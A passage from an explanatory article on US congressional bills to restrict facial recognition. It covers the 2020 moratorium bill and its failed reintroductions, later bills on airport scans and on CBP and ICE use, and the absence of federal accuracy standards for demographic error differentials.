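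Markey, Senator Jeff Merkley and Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Ayanna Pressley introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act in June 2020, a day after the *New York Times* reported on Williams. The bill would have stopped federal agencies using facial recognition until Congress passed a law expressly allowing it. The sponsors' announcement cited NIST's 100-fold figure for black, brown and Asian people compared with white men, without explaining that it was the top of a range for false positives in one-to-one matching.

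Under the bill, any law lifting the moratorium would have had to set accuracy standards, including by sex, skin colour and age, and protect privacy, due process and free speech. Equal error rates alone would not have been enough to lift the moratorium. Congress did not pass the bill, either then or when its sponsors reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023.

Newer bills focus more on consent and surveillance. In May 2025 Merkley and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the Traveler Privacy Protection Act, which would restrict face scans at airport security and protect travellers' right to refuse them. In February 2026 Markey, Jayapal and others proposed to bar CBP and Immigration and Customs Enforcement from using facial recognition. Neither bill has become law.

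ITIF had complained that critics would not say how accurate the technology must be, and asked the government to set standards for the systems it uses. Grother and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had formally specified how large a demographic differential was tolerable in any biometric application, and Congress has not set a limit since.
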